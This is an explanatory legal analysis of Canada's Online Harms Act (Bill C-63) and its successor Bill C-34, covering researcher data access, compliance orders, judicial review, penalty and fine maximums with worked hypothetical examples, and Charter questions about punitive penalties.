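The Commission could have left some of the checking to outside organizations. Sections 73 to 77 would have let it accredit organizations, but not individuals. An organization's main purpose had to be research, education, advocacy or raising awareness, and its work had to relate to the Act's aims. Once accredited, it could have seen the inventories in operators' digital safety plans, which listed the electronic data on which most of each plan was based. It could then have asked the Commission to order an operator to provide specific data for a particular project.

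The request had to name the people who would use the data and explain how they would protect it. An operator could ask the Commission to change or cancel an order that it could not comply with or that would cause it undue hardship. If the operator failed to comply, the researchers could complain to the Commission.

The inventories had some large gaps. They left out the content that users posted, so a team studying how hateful posts spread could not have obtained the posts this way. They also did not have to list the data behind a company's own research into harmful content and risky design. The plan would have summarized that research, but outsiders could not have used these sections to get the data and check it. The inventories also covered only data the operator had used to prepare the plan, which would have given a cautious company a reason to use less.

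C-34 extends the scheme to chatbots and other regulated online services but removes advocacy and awareness from the list of qualifying purposes. A child-protection charity that mainly campaigns could no longer get accreditation, even if it also did serious research. The change would reduce the risk that companies have to give sensitive data to their opponents, but it would also exclude some of the groups with the most reason to examine that data.

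### Compliance orders and the Federal Court

Section 94 would have let the Commission order an operator to take or stop "any measure to ensure compliance" if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the operator was breaking or had broken the Act, without first having to prove a violation. For example, it might have ordered a platform to repair its flagging tool, hire moderators who could read Punjabi, or stop recommending certain material to children. C-34 keeps this power in almost the same words.

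The Commission could have ordered "any measure", but only to make an operator comply with a duty that the Act already imposed. The Act did not require operators to delete particular hateful or violent posts, so the Commission would have struggled to justify an order to delete one. It could more easily have ordered a change in how the service dealt with such posts generally. The Commission could have given these orders only to operators, so it could not have ordered internet providers to block a foreign site that ignored the Commission. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court for such an order.

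Under section 95, the Commission could have turned any of its orders into a Federal Court order by filing a certified copy with the court's registrar, without a judge having to reconsider the case. An operator that then disobeyed the order would have risked being found in contempt of court, as well as facing the penalties and fines in the Act.

### Fairness without an appeal

Neither bill creates a right to appeal the Commission's decisions to a court. Because the evidence rules are also informal, a company that has to redesign its service or a user whose post has been removed could seem to have very little protection.

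The Commission would still have owed both of them a duty of fairness. Section 87 refers to this duty directly, and Canadian courts impose it on public bodies anyway. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that the requirements of fairness depend on the circumstances, including how much the decision matters to the person affected. Section 94 does not mention a hearing, but before making a costly compliance order the Commission would almost certainly have had to tell the company the case against it and let it reply. Fairness also allows urgent steps such as the interim takedown order, provided that a real chance to respond follows. The lack of a deadline for the final decision is therefore more troubling than the interim order itself.

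People could also have asked a court for judicial review, as the Charter Statement confirms for takedown orders. Under the Federal Courts Act, the Federal Court hears challenges to decisions by federal boards and commissions, except those by listed bodies such as the CRTC, which go to the Federal Court of Appeal. Neither C-63 nor C-34 adds the Digital Safety Commission to that list, so the Federal Court would hear the case. An applicant normally has 30 days to apply, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

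Judicial review is narrower than an appeal. Under *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), judges normally ask whether a decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one. If Parliament had provided an appeal, they would have decided questions of law for themselves. The difference matters because so much would have depended on how the Commission interpreted loose words like "adequate". Judges give less leeway on procedural fairness, so a company that never got to see the evidence against it would have had a good case.

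A large platform could afford to bring that case, but a person trying to restore a single lawful photo, or a victim whose complaint the Commission had wrongly dismissed, probably couldn't. A quick review by a different member of the Commission would help them more than an appeal to a court, but C-34 doesn't provide for that either.

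## How much could a company have been made to pay?

The Digital Safety Commission could have imposed a penalty of up to 6% of a company's gross global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater. A court could have fined an operator up to 8% or C$25 million for defying the Commission or lying to it. Bill C-34 would lower the maximum percentages to 3% for penalties and 5% for the largest fines. Neither bill sets a minimum.

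### Penalties and fines

The Online Harms Act divided breaches into violations and offences. The Commission would have dealt with violations itself by imposing an administrative monetary penalty, meant to bring about compliance. Offences would have gone to court, where a conviction could have led to a fine. Benmoussa and colleagues explain that an administrative penalty involves no trial and leaves no criminal record.

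Under section 96 of the House of Commons text of Bill C-63, an operator could have committed a violation by breaching any provision of the Act or its regulations, or by disobeying, obstructing or misleading the Commission. Even a social media company too small to be regulated could have committed one, for example by refusing to disclose its user numbers.

The list of offences was much shorter and did not include breaches of operators' basic duties. A platform with inadequate safety measures would have committed a violation, but it would have risked prosecution over those measures only if it had disobeyed a Commission order to improve them.

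Some acts, such as disobeying an order or making a false statement, could have led to either a penalty or a fine, but section 116 would have barred the authorities from pursuing both for the same act. The Commission would usually have had good reason to prefer a penalty. It could have decided the case itself, and would have needed only to find that the violation was more likely than not. A prosecutor would have had to prove an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, and for a large company the maximum fine was only a third higher than the maximum penalty.

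### From a notice to a payment

Suppose a platform had no working tool for flagging harmful posts, which section 59 required. An authorized official with reasonable grounds to believe this could have served the company with a notice of violation, setting out the breach and the proposed penalty. The official would have had three years to do so from the day the Commission learned of the problem. The company could then have:

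- paid, which would have ended the case but left it with a violation on its record;
- contested the violation or the amount before the Commission;
- entered into an undertaking, a settlement in which it accepted conditions, and sometimes a payment, in place of penalty proceedings.

If a company did nothing by the deadline, the law would have treated it as having committed the violation, and it would have owed the full amount.

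In a contested case, the Commission would have had to decide on a balance of probabilities whether the company had committed the violation. The government's Charter Statement on C-63 describes a looser test, with "reasonable grounds to believe" being enough for a penalty, but the bill uses that test only for issuing the notice. If the Commission found a violation, it could have imposed the proposed amount, a smaller amount or nothing. It could not have raised the amount, so a company that could afford the lawyers would have had little to lose by contesting.

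An undertaking would often have suited both sides. The company could have offered one at any time, even before receiving a notice, and promised to repair its flagging tool by a certain date. The Commission could then no longer have penalized it for the acts that the undertaking covered. The Act set no limit on what the company might agree to pay and did not require an admission of wrongdoing. A short-staffed regulator might have been tempted to settle too cheaply. Section 119 allowed the Commission to publish the agreement, which would have let outsiders judge it, but did not require publication.

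Section 102 listed the factors the Commission would have had to consider when setting the amount: the nature and scope of the violation, the company's record under the Act, what it had gained from the violation, its ability to pay, the likely effect on its business, and the purpose of the penalty. Cabinet could have added more factors, and the Commission could have considered anything else relevant. The section gave no figures for typical cases, so companies would have had little idea what an ordinary violation would cost until the Commission had decided a few cases.

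A company would have escaped liability if it proved due diligence, roughly meaning that it had taken all reasonable care to prevent the violation. This defence mattered because section 115 would have held companies responsible for what their employees and agents did, even if nobody could identify the individual. If a moderator had wrongly dismissed a flag, for example, the platform could have pointed to its training and checks, though this defence would have been harder to prove if it had just halved its moderation team.

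The Commission could have published the violation and the penalty, and made the company publish a notice too. If the company still did not pay, the Commission could have registered the debt in the Federal Court, which would have given it the force of a judgment. This would have worked well against a company with an office or bank accounts in Canada, but badly against a foreign site with neither, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties.

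### Offences and the fines for them

An operator would have committed an offence under section 120 by disobeying a Commission order, breaking an undertaking, obstructing the Commission or its inspectors, or making false or misleading statements to them. Withholding information the Commission had demanded about the company's revenue or a suspected violation would also have been an offence, as would refusing to publish a notice.

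All these offences concern how a company treated the regulator. A platform that left up one intimate photo after the Commission had ordered it blocked would have faced the same maximum fine as one that lied about its whole moderation system. On indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, the maximum would have been 8% of gross global revenue or $25 million, whichever was greater. On summary conviction, which is simpler and quicker, it would have been 7% or $20 million. Due diligence would again have been a defence.

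Section 121 set lower maximums for everyone else, such as a contractor that stored a platform's files. They would have committed an offence only if they failed to help an inspector during a visit or ignored an inspector's demand for information. A court could have fined a company up to 3% of its revenue or $10 million on indictment, and 2% or $5 million on summary conviction. It could have fined an individual any amount on indictment, and up to $50,000 on summary conviction. Oddly, an operator that ignored the same demand for information would have committed only a violation, unless its refusal amounted to obstruction.

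None of these offences carried a prison term, and section 124 also ruled out prison for failing to pay the fine.

### Two invented companies

Under C-63, a forum with worldwide revenue of $50 million a year would have faced a maximum penalty of $10 million, the fixed amount, because six per cent of its revenue is only $3 million. A platform with revenue of $100 billion would have faced a maximum of $6 billion. The percentage would have set the maximum for any company with revenue above about $167 million.

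Pinechat, the smaller company, would have faced a harsher maximum relative to its size, at 20% of its annual revenue compared with about 6% for Globegram. For an offence tried on indictment, the maximum would have been $25 million for Pinechat, half its annual revenue, and $8 billion for Globegram. The Commission would have had to consider Pinechat's ability to pay, but only as one of several factors. A lower fixed amount for small services would have protected them better.

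Section 97 made the theoretical totals far larger, because each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate violation. If Globegram's flagging tool had stayed broken for 30 days, 30 maximum penalties would have come to $180 billion, nearly twice its annual revenue. Pinechat's total would have been $300 million, or six years' revenue.

These totals are legal ceilings and give almost no indication of what the Commission would have charged. It would have had to set a penalty that promoted compliance, and bankrupting a company would not have done that. The daily rule was of more practical use because, without it, a company that earned more from a breach than the maximum penalty could have paid once and continued the breach.

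### Lower percentages in C-34

C-34 keeps these procedures in almost the same words and extends them to chatbots and some other online services. Its first-reading text in the House of Commons lowers most of the maximums. Where the table gives two figures, the greater applies.

| | C-63 | C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a violation | 6% or $10 million | 3% or $10 million |
| Operator's offence, on indictment | 8% or $25 million | 5% or $20 million |
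| Operator's offence, summary conviction | 7% or $20 million | 4% or $15 million |
| Another company's offence, on indictment | 3% or $10 million | 1.5% or $5 million |
| Another company's offence, summary conviction | 2% or $5 million | 1% or $3 million |
| Another individual's offence, on indictment | Court's discretion | Court's discretion |
| Another individual's offence, summary conviction | $50,000 | $50,000 |
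| Which revenue counts | Left to cabinet regulations | Previous year's, for the whole corporate group |

Under C-34, Globegram's maximum penalty would fall to $3 billion. Pinechat's would stay at $10 million because the bill keeps that fixed amount, and the percentage would set the maximum only for companies with revenue above about $333 million.

The bill's summary does not mention the cut, and it is unclear why the government made it. The 6% in C-63 matched the maximum in the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, the Competition Act uses 3% of worldwide revenue in some cases where a company has abused its dominance of a market. One guess is that the drafters wanted to follow a Canadian model.

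C-34 might raise the maximum for some companies. Suppose a subsidiary with revenue of $2 billion runs Globegram's platform. C-63 did not specify whether the parent company's revenue counted. If cabinet had decided not to count it, the maximum penalty would have been $120 million, though cabinet might well have counted the whole group's revenue. Section 4 of C-34's Digital Safety Act counts the group's revenue if one company wholly owns the other or they consolidate their financial statements, so the maximum would be $3 billion.

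### Would platforms have deleted lawful posts?

The JCCF argues that C-34's severe penalties would give platforms "incentives to over-remove legitimate expression", especially because a new regulator would interpret vague standards such as "adequate" and "foments hatred". The objection applies at least as well to C-63, which used the same standards and set a higher maximum penalty.

The penalties would have given platforms an incentive to remove too much. A platform that did too little about hateful posts could have faced a large penalty, while one that deleted too many lawful posts would usually have faced none. Section 55(3), the Act's safeguard against unreasonable limits on expression, would have helped a platform resist if the Commission had wanted it to remove every angry post about immigration. But the section would not have stopped the platform from choosing to remove those posts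 itself, so it would have done little for users of a company that cared more about avoiding penalties than about their speech.

There are good reasons to doubt that the penalties would have made platforms delete too much. The Commission would have judged a platform's measures against hatred as a whole, so leaving up one borderline post would not normally have been a violation. The platform could also have stopped recommending such posts instead of deleting them. MediaPolicy.ca similarly notes that C-34 would leave companies to decide how to deal with hate speech, though it accepts that they might choose to delete too much. The due diligence defence would also have protected a company that took reasonable care but still made mistakes.

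These replies are weaker for removable content, because a platform had to act on each flag. A platform that was unsure whether an adult had consented to a nude photo would have been safer blocking it. The danger to lawful speech was therefore greatest for a fairly narrow range of posts.

A large penalty worries companies more when the rules are unclear. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the heritage committee on 1 December that C-34 does not specify what measures platforms must take against harmful content. A company unsure which measures are "adequate" has a reason to delete more than it needs to, and clear rules might reduce that incentive more than a lower maximum penalty would.

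A much lower maximum would also make the law easy for the largest companies to ignore. Globegram takes in more than $10 million in revenue an hour, so it could treat a penalty of that size as a running cost. It seems better to keep the large maximum and give users more protection against careless deletion. C-63 let users ask for reconsideration only when a platform blocked their post as removable content. Extending that right to posts deleted as hateful would have addressed the problem more directly.

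### Is a $6 billion penalty a punishment?

Section 98 stated that the purpose of a penalty was "to promote compliance with this Act and not to punish". The distinction matters because section 11 of the Charter gives anyone charged with an offence the right to be presumed innocent and to have a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. If section 11 had applied to the Commission's penalties, C-63's procedure would have been highly vulnerable to a Charter challenge, because the Commission's own officials would have accused the company, the Commission would have judged it, and the company would have had to prove its due diligence.

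Parliament cannot avoid section 11 of the Charter just by calling a penalty administrative. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Charter Statement on the newer bill, explains that the section applies if proceedings are criminal in nature or lead to "true penal consequences". These include imprisonment and fines out of proportion to what the regulator needs to achieve its purposes.

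The leading case on large penalties is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Guindon v. Canada* (2015). According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds the constitutional validity of administrative monetary penalties*, the tax authorities assessed Julie Guindon $546,747 in penalties under a law on false statements that other people could use for tax purposes. She argued that this was really a criminal punishment, and lost. The Court considered the size of the penalty, who received the money, whether regulatory needs or the principles of criminal sentencing determined the amount, and whether the penalty carried a stigma.

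York University's *Guindon v Canada* (2015), a commentary on the case, reports that Guindon and an advocacy group also proposed a fixed limit of one-fifth of the criminal penalty. The Court did not accept it. Such a limit would have ruled out C-63's maximum administrative penalty of 6%, which is three-quarters of its maximum criminal fine of 8%.

Under the Court's factors, C-63's penalties look mostly administrative. The list in section 102 covers compliance, gain and ability to pay, but not denouncing wrongdoers. The money would have gone to the treasury, as fines do, but tax penalties go there too. Publishing a company's violation would have carried some stigma, though less than a criminal conviction. The size of the penalties is the difficult factor to assess. York University's *SCC Denies Charter Protection to Tax Adviser* (2015), a more critical commentary, calls the test for when a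 penalty becomes punitive "unfortunately very vague".

Google recently challenged a much larger potential penalty in a Competition Act case about its advertising business. The Act allows a penalty of three times the benefit from the conduct or, if that can't reasonably be calculated, 3% of worldwide revenue. According to PPC Land's *Canada's $91B Google ad tech case clears its biggest legal hurdle yet*, Google argued that this formula could produce a penalty of more than $91 billion and that such a penalty would be a true penal consequence. The Competition Bureau's *Statement by Acting Commissioner of Competition* (2026) announced on 4 March that the Competition Tribunal had dismissed the challenge.

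The Tribunal's ruling helps the case for both online safety bills but does not settle it. The ruling does not bind the courts, and the Competition Act links the penalty first to what the company gained, while C-63 and C-34 treat gain as only one factor. The Competition Bureau also has to persuade a separate tribunal to order a penalty, while the Digital Safety Commission would both investigate and decide.

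The Charter Statement on C-63 argues that the Act, "properly interpreted and applied", would not have authorized a penalty large enough to be a true penal consequence. This seems right, but it means the Commission could not have imposed the full 6% in every case. A $6 billion penalty for a flagging tool that Globegram repaired within a week would be hard to describe as anything but punishment. The same penalty might be lawful if Globegram had ignored the Commission for years and made more than $6 billion by doing so.
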